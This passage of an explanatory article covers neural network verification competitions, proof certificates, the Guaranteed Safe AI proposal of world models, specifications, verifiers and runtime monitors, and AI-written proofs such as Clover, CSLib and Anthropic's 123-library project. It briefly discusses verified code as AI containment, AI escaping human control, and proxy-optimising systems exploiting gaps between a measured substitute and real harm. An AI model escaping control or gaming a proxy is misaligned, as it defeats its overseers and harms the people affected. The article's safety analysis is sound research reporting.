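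Wu and colleagues also write that Marabou's performance is "on par with state-of-the-art verification tools". They cite VNN-COMP, an annual competition in which the organisers run every tool on the same problems, with machines of equal cost. Marabou came second of seven in 2023, ahead of every other tool that ran without a graphics processor, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*. In 2024 it came third of eight, according to Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, who list the same version of its code as in 2023.

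Marabou has not appeared in the rankings since. It is not among the seven tools in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, or the thirteen in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The claim of parity was fair for 2023, but the last two competitions provide no evidence that it still holds. Marabou's absence doesn't show that it would have lost, and a tool can be useful for its range of functions even if others are faster.

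α,β-CROWN won all four of these competitions. It computes linear bounds like those in the worked example, but for many cases at once on a graphics processor, and splits when the bounds are too loose. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University had built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

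ACAS Xu is still one of the benchmarks and now has 186 problems. In 2026, three tools solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. Some of these problems had originally taken days or never finished.

Other problems still run into the exponential worst case. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. α,β-CROWN failed to answer 2,994 of 60,000 robustness questions about them within 1,000 seconds. For one pair of networks, widening the layers more than doubled the failures, from 658 to 1,433 out of 10,000. Difficulty also depends on how a network is written down. The tool Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify, because the bounds can settle the state of fewer of its ReLUs.

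### Rounding errors and certificates

Reluplex could run out of time, and in principle rounding errors could also lead it to produce a false proof. SMT solvers normally calculate with exact fractions, but a large network can require millions of simplex steps, and exact arithmetic would make these at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues therefore used floating-point numbers, which computers round after each operation. Their program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They acknowledged that this safeguard raises confidence but "does not guarantee soundness".

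In the worked example, the maximum of z is exactly 0.5, so the claim "z is always below 0.5" is false. A solver whose rounding turned that maximum into 0.4999999 would wrongly report the claim as proved.

Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers in practice. The α,β-CROWN team found that Marabou's competition version could report "no counterexample" on some image networks where counterexamples were expected. Marabou had passed the problem to Gurobi, which returned that answer, and Brix and colleagues do not say whether rounding was the cause. In the main track of the 2026 competition, the organisers counted 94 results from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

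Barrett and Katz responded by applying proof certificates to networks. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues made Marabou record a tree with one branch for each case it considered. Each branch ends with a short list of multipliers, which a checker uses to add up the constraints and reach a contradiction. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

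For the two-ReLU network, the tree has two branches. When h1 is active, z = x − 2·h2. Every ReLU's output is at least 0 and at least its input, so h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ x − 0.5. Adding these, each with multiplier 1, gives 2·h2 ≥ x − 0.5. Then z ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which contradicts z ≥ 0.6. When h1 is inactive, z = −2·h2, and h2 ≥ 0 with multiplier 2 gives z ≤ 0. The checker only has to multiply and add, regardless of how much the solver rounded.

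The group tested proof production on 180 ACAS Xu queries, of which Marabou reported 113 as unsatisfiable. Proof production succeeded in almost all cases and added 5.7% to the running time on average. Checking a certificate was usually much faster than solving the query. This is a strong result, though the networks were small. As of 2024, Marabou could produce proofs with only some of its features, not including parallel solving, and a formally verified checker with exact arithmetic was still under development. VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, but its organisers name them as a long-term goal.

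Even a perfect certificate may not account for rounding errors. Many verifiers treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but the network that runs on a computer rounds at every layer. If an output lies very close to the forbidden region, it may be inside the region in one version and outside it in the other. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance when they checked counterexamples, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. The 2026 rules removed the tolerance for inputs. A counterexample whose output misses the forbidden region by up to 0.0001 is not penalized, but it can no longer overturn another tool's proof.

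### From one answer to a whole flight

The second row of the ACAS Xu table shows a different kind of failure, in which the specification was wrong. The solver found that 35 of 36 networks broke the property, and the team then decided that this behaviour was acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory, so one that has just advised a turn may rate "clear" as the worst option even when the intruder is far away. The counterexamples exposed this error in the specification. Leaving something important out of a specification is more dangerous, because no counterexample will reveal the omission.

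Robustness, the most common property in the competition, has a gap of this kind. It usually means that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer, even if that answer is wrong. A network that labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign is still robust around that image if it gives every slightly altered version the same label.

The ACAS Xu properties also concern one advisory at a time. The property "never report clear when an intruder is close ahead" doesn't specify which turn is right, or guarantee that the aircraft will miss each other if the pilot follows the advice for the next minute. Katz and colleagues left that question for later work.

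Answering it requires verifying a loop. The network reads the state of the aircraft and chooses an action, the action changes the state, and the network reads the new state. Researchers call this a neural feedback system. A forward analysis starts from all permitted initial states and computes a set containing every state reachable after one step, then another for two steps, and so on. Each set has to be a little too large, for the same reason that the triangles in the worked example were, and the excess accumulates. After enough steps, the set may include a collision that could never happen.

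Barrett's work with colleagues in 2025 and 2026 addresses such systems. Their FABRIC strategy combines forward analysis with backward analysis, which starts from the goal or from the unsafe states and computes which earlier states lead there. For example, if every state the system can reach after ten steps belongs to a set that backward analysis has shown is certain to reach the goal safely, the forward analysis can stop there, so less error builds up.

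Such proofs depend on a mathematical model of the physical system as well as on the network. The systems are also small so far. The control tasks in VNN-COMP's safety-certificate benchmark have two to six state variables, and their networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

### How large a network can be

The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 parameters each. The largest network in the 2026 competition, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million. Kimi K2, an openly available language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet-16.

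How hard a network is to verify depends on the size of the input region as well as the number of parameters. In some of the VGGNet-16 problems, only one pixel varies. Another benchmark uses image-generating networks with up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers vary, and α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems.

The architecture also matters. Language models are transformers, which multiply computed values together and use smooth functions instead of simple two-piece ones, so splitting a unit into "active" and "inactive" is not enough. The competition's benchmark for vision transformers uses networks of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, which their designers kept shallow and narrow. Kimi K2 has more than ten million times as many parameters. The benchmark networks classify small images with about 60% accuracy, and verifiers must determine whether changing each colour value by at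 most 1/255 can alter the answer.

One benchmark tests whether a text classifier still recognises a question such as "are you a robot?" when somebody rephrases it or makes a typing error. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list. The verifier checks only the small network, on a box of lists that contains the rephrasings the designers generated. The proof does not cover a new rephrasing that the language model places outside the box.

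## Guarantees for AI systems: Barrett's public statements and the checking of AI-written code

No current verifier can handle a network the size of a large language model, so a guarantee about an advanced AI system requires another method. Barrett has supported two alternatives. One is to put a separate checker between an AI system and the world. The other, which Barrett now works on, is to have AI write code together with a proof that the code is correct.

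### Barrett's view of the risks

Barrett discussed the dangers of AI in an interview with the website Thought Economics, which also interviewed the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The interview is undated, but its biographical note mentions Barrett's 2024 award, so it appeared that year or later.

Barrett said that artificial general intelligence could be one year away or a hundred, and that nobody knows. Barrett thought it had not arrived yet because language models were still passive: their weights were fixed, and they calculated an output from an input without real memory or reflection. That description was soon outdated, and by February 2026 Barrett was co-writing a paper about AI agents that write more and more of the world's code.

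Barrett considered human misuse the main risk for now, including misinformation, fraud and attempts to get past security systems. Barrett did not think it highly likely that a superintelligent AI would threaten humanity, but considered the possibility uncertain enough to prepare for. Barrett was more worried about people coming to trust flawed AI agents. Experts benefit from AI because they notice its mistakes, while non-experts can't tell when it is going wrong. Barrett had tried to persuade companies not to put a language model on their websites without human oversight, but they had not listened.

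Barrett said there was "absolutely" a role for political intervention but doubted that the political will existed. People often take safety seriously only after a catastrophe, and some of his acquaintances hoped for a "Goldilocks" bad experience with AI, presumably one just bad enough to change minds.

Barrett preferred AI that is "safe by design". Developers would first ask what guarantees they can make about a system and then build it to meet them, instead of training it on all available data and seeing what comes out. Barrett knew of companies and professors working on this, but nobody had yet produced a viable prototype. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, Barrett also argues for techniques that explain complex AI systems or break them into understandable parts, and expects them to be crucial for reducing existential risk.

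Other researchers have become more receptive to formal verification. In the conference talk *CSLib*, Barrett (2026) recalled a Google workshop in June 2023 where participants worried that generative AI would find security holes. When Barrett suggested formal verification as a solution, no one responded. At a summit on "guaranteed safe AI" in San Francisco in March 2025, almost every speaker brought up formal methods, and Barrett had nothing to add.

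### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The idea behind that summit has its fullest statement in a position paper with 17 authors. Barrett is one of nine contributing authors and did not lead the work, so the paper is better evidence of what Barrett supports than of what Barrett devised. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that a safety-critical AI system should come with three things:

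- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof or another quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right.

Most neural network verification, including the ACAS Xu proofs, has no world model and covers only a network's outputs, not their consequences.

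Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of their levels:

| Part | Weak | Stronger | Near or at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: rules in ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to define | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
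| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 8: a search that shows how much it has not yet covered | 9: a proved upper limit on the probability of failure |

They consider a verifier strong only at level 8 or above. A formal proof counts as level 9, even if its specification is only level 3.

For example, suppose the specification is that a self-driving car travelling at 20 metres per second never hits a stationary obstacle. The world model assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle at least 60 metres ahead, that the brakes respond within half a second, and that they then slow the car by at least 5 metres per second every second. The car travels at most 10 metres before the brakes respond and at most 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking. It therefore stops within 50 metres, before reaching the obstacle, which proves the specification under these assumptions.

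On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is then 10 + 100 = 110 metres. The theorem is still true, but its assumptions no longer hold. Dalrymple and colleagues would add monitors that check the assumptions while the car is driving, and a backup controller with a smaller set of core safety rules. If a monitor detected the ice in time, the backup could slow the car to 14 metres per second, and the car could then stop within 56 metres.

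A harder problem with the assumption about the sensors is that nobody can define exactly which camera images contain an obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that engineers can often define safety for a whole car even when they can't define correctness for its vision network. Defining safety for the whole car helps with the specification, but someone still has to establish how often the network misses an obstacle.

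Even writing the specification is difficult for a chatbot. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the recipient. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Engineers could use a measurable substitute for harm, but a system that optimises hard against a substitute tends to find cases where the substitute does not match real harm.

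### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The braking proof needed only a few numbers. A model of a city or an economy would need far more, and the world may be too chaotic for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this objection and give three replies.

The guarantee can take the model's uncertainty into account. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. This is correct, but it requires a very accurate model. With ten steps per second and a one-in-a-million chance of error at each step, the guaranteed probability falls to 96% after an hour and 70% after ten hours.

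They also argue that an AI could be dangerous enough to escape human control only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would require the world to be predictable enough to model. But a model that is good enough for an AI to plan with may be impossible for a human to audit. They doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable, and suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to cover all of them. But less can be proved as the set grows, and no moving car could be proved safe if a pedestrian might do anything.

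Their last reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is the most convincing of the three replies because outsiders can only challenge assumptions they can see, though explicit assumptions can still be false.

Yampolskiy argues in the Thought Economics interview that proofs work reasonably well for static software with a written design, but are less suited to AI systems. An AI system learns and changes, and its developers grow it instead of designing it. Barrett's remark that a language model's weights are fixed partly answers this objection. Dalrymple and colleagues give a fuller answer, that the verifier can check each output before anybody acts on it, whatever produced that output. The AI can then change, as long as the checker and the specification stay the same.

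Yampolskiy also argued that every verifier makes mistakes, whether a mathematician, a program or the whole mathematical community, so each would need another to check it, without end. When a mistake could kill everyone, he argued, even one failure in a billion tries is too many. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that checking a proof is much easier than finding one and takes only a few hundred lines of code, which people can inspect. Yampolskiy is right that this never reaches certainty, and the bugs Philipp points to in existing proof checkers show that the concern is real. Still, a small, verified checker is much less likely to fail than the world model or the specification.

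### Clover: comparing code, comments and annotations

Software avoids much of the modelling problem, because the rules of a programming language are far simpler than those of a city. One of the paper's examples is an AI that translates programs from C into Rust. The world model for this task only has to define the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do.

Barrett calls reasoning about code the "base camp" for the Everest of AI safety. AI agents could attach proofs to the code they exchange, so that they would not have to trust one another. Barrett also describes verified code as an early form of AI containment, since even a superintelligent AI "would be bound by the formal framework". However, the AI could still do anything that the code's specification does not forbid.

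Writing the specification is therefore the critical step, and it has traditionally required experts. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), which Barrett co-wrote, tested whether a language model could help without weakening the guarantee. It requires every program to have code, an English comment describing its purpose, and formal annotations stating what must be true before the program runs and what it guarantees afterwards.

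Their main example finds the largest number m in a list. The annotations require a non-empty list and guarantee that m is at least as large as every item and is itself in the list. Both guarantees are necessary. Without the second, a program could return the largest number plus one and still be formally proved correct.

Clover, their tool, looks for such gaps with six checks. In one, the verification tool Dafny tries to prove that the code satisfies the annotations. In each of the others, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, sees only one part and writes another from it, and Clover compares the result with the original. The last column gives the number of correct programs, out of 60, that passed each check within ten tries:

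| Starting part | Target part | Test | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Annotations | Dafny proves that the code satisfies them | 60 |
| Annotations | Code | Old and new code agree on five inputs | 57 |
| Comment | Annotations | Dafny proves that old and new are equivalent | 53 |
| Annotations | Comment | GPT-4 judges whether the meaning is the same | 60 |
| Comment | Code | Old and new code agree on five inputs | 56 |
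| Code | Comment | GPT-4 judges whether the meaning is the same | 60 |

Of the 60 textbook programs, 52 passed all six checks. Sun and colleagues also made four faulty variants of each program, and Clover rejected all 240. Dafny alone would have accepted them all, because the variants were designed so that the code still satisfied its annotations.

The check from annotations to code rejected only 16 of the 60 variants whose annotations were too weak, presumably because GPT-4 could guess the intended program from an incomplete description. The check from comment to annotations rejected all 60, since Dafny does not fill in missing details.

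Clover also found errors that its developers had not planted. Of 50 programs in another group's dataset, 33 were simple enough for it to handle, and it rejected nine of these. Six of the nine were faulty. Five of those had comments that contradicted their annotations, and one had annotations too weak to express the requirements. In another test, GPT-4 made 20 attempts per program to write code and annotations from the comment alone. Clover accepted a correct version for 39 of the 60 programs and never accepted a wrong one.

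These are strong results for a filter, but the programs were tiny, each with a single method and no helper functions. Sun and colleagues also left out the case in which the code, comment and annotations are all wrong in the same way. Consistency checks can't detect that, and it could easily happen if one model misinterprets a request and then writes all three. Barrett and colleagues have since built VeriStruct, which generates specifications and proofs for whole data structures in Rust and repairs those that the verifier rejects.

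### CSLib: a shared library in Lean

Checking larger programs requires many definitions and proved facts. Mathematicians have a collection of these in Mathlib, a library for the proof assistant Lean, and AI developers have used it to train systems that prove theorems. *CSLib* (Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), a white paper with the same title as Barrett's talk, describes an equivalent library for computer science. Barrett sits on the library's steering committee with researchers from Amazon, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Another member, Leonardo de Moura, was developing a similar solver when Barrett built CVC, and later created Lean.

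They motivate the project by pointing to how much work older proofs took. The developers of seL4, the first formally verified operating system kernel, needed more than 20 person-years and about 480,000 lines of specification and proof. A drone that ran on seL4 withstood six weeks of attacks by an expert team, but few companies could justify that much effort.

CSLib has two parts. The first consists of definitions and theorems about algorithms, programming languages and models of computation; *Computer Science as Infrastructure* (2026) covers its first components. The second is a language called Boole, which looks like ordinary pseudocode. The plan is to translate programs from languages such as Rust and Python into Boole, which then generates the statements to be proved in Lean.

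The white paper includes a small Boole program. It starts with sum = 0 and i = 0, and while i is less than n it adds i to sum and then increases i by 1. The programmer supplies an invariant, a statement that must hold before and after every pass through the loop, which here is essentially sum = i(i − 1)/2. The proof has three steps:

1. At the start, i and sum are both 0, so the invariant holds.
2. If it holds before a pass, then afterwards the sum is i(i − 1)/2 + i = (i + 1)i/2, which is the invariant for i + 1.
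3. When the loop ends, i = n, so sum = n(n − 1)/2.

A Lean command sends each step to a solver such as cvc5, obtains a proof certificate and replays it in Lean.

The proof is correct, but the caption describes the program as computing the sum of the first n positive integers. For n = 3, that sum is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, but the program computes 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. Lean cannot detect the mismatch because the formal statement contains the same mistake as the code. Clover's comparison of the comment with the annotations is designed to catch this kind of error.

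Barrett and colleagues expect AI to speed up CSLib's growth, but they restrict it to an advisory role, and people review every contribution. They worry that an AI might write a faulty definition, which would undermine every theorem that uses it. They hope that by the end of 2027 the library will have helped someone verify at least one sizeable real system from end to end.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

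Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) presented proofs that its model Claude had written for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each test became a specification that the program must exit normally for every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.

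The work took a few weeks and covered 239 such test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). It also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed. Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked the proofs.

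This is strong evidence against the old view that verification is too expensive for ordinary software. However, the comparison with seL4 favors the new method, because "does not crash" is a much weaker specification than a full description of what an operating system kernel must do. A decompression program that always returned an empty file would meet the weaker specification, unless the test also contained an assertion about the output. Claude proved the stronger result that zlib, the compression code in the Linux kernel, conforms to the published standard.

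The guarantees also depend on a model of the computer. They cover single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V chips, with a fixed amount of memory and simplified Linux behaviour. Compiling the same library for another chip produces a different program, which needs its own proof. Others are extending the approach. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86, a far more common family of chips.

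CSLib's rules would require people to review 180 million lines by hand, which nobody can do. This hardly matters for the proofs themselves. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that a language model may "hallucinate nonsense" in a proof without doing harm, because the checker will reject it and make the model try again. People still have to read the specifications and the model of the computer, which are much shorter.

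The proofs don't show anything about Claude's character, such as whether it is honest, whether it would write safe code without a checker, or how it would behave as an agent on a live system. For these programs, nobody needs to know, because the proofs would be just as valid if a malicious model had written them. But most of what people ask of an AI system, such as advice or decisions, has no specification to check it against.

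### When the specification is wrong

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty moves to specifications and models. A wrong specification undermines a proof because the checker only compares the program with the specification it receives. If both contain the same error, the proof succeeds, and users may trust the program more than they would an unverified one.

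Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) documents a case involving a cryptographic library written by the company Cryspen. The library implements ML-KEM, a US standard for agreeing on secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. According to Symbolic Software, which is in a public dispute with Cryspen, the library's formal specification had computed a different function from the standard's since its first version in August 2024. The developers had also told their proof tool to accept the relevant part without a proof, so nothing revealed the mismatch, and the project's status page listed that part as verified. Even a finished proof would only have shown that the code matched the wrong function.

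A specification can also be correct but cover less than people assume. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify all the core components of a system that produces proofs of computations. Gunton, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, later found that the work had established strong security properties for parts of the system. He also described known limitations and newly discovered gaps.

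In the ML-KEM case, an outsider could compare the specification with a published standard. But someone who asks an AI for a new program usually has only their own request, often a few sentences long, and has to judge whether pages of formal logic express what they meant.
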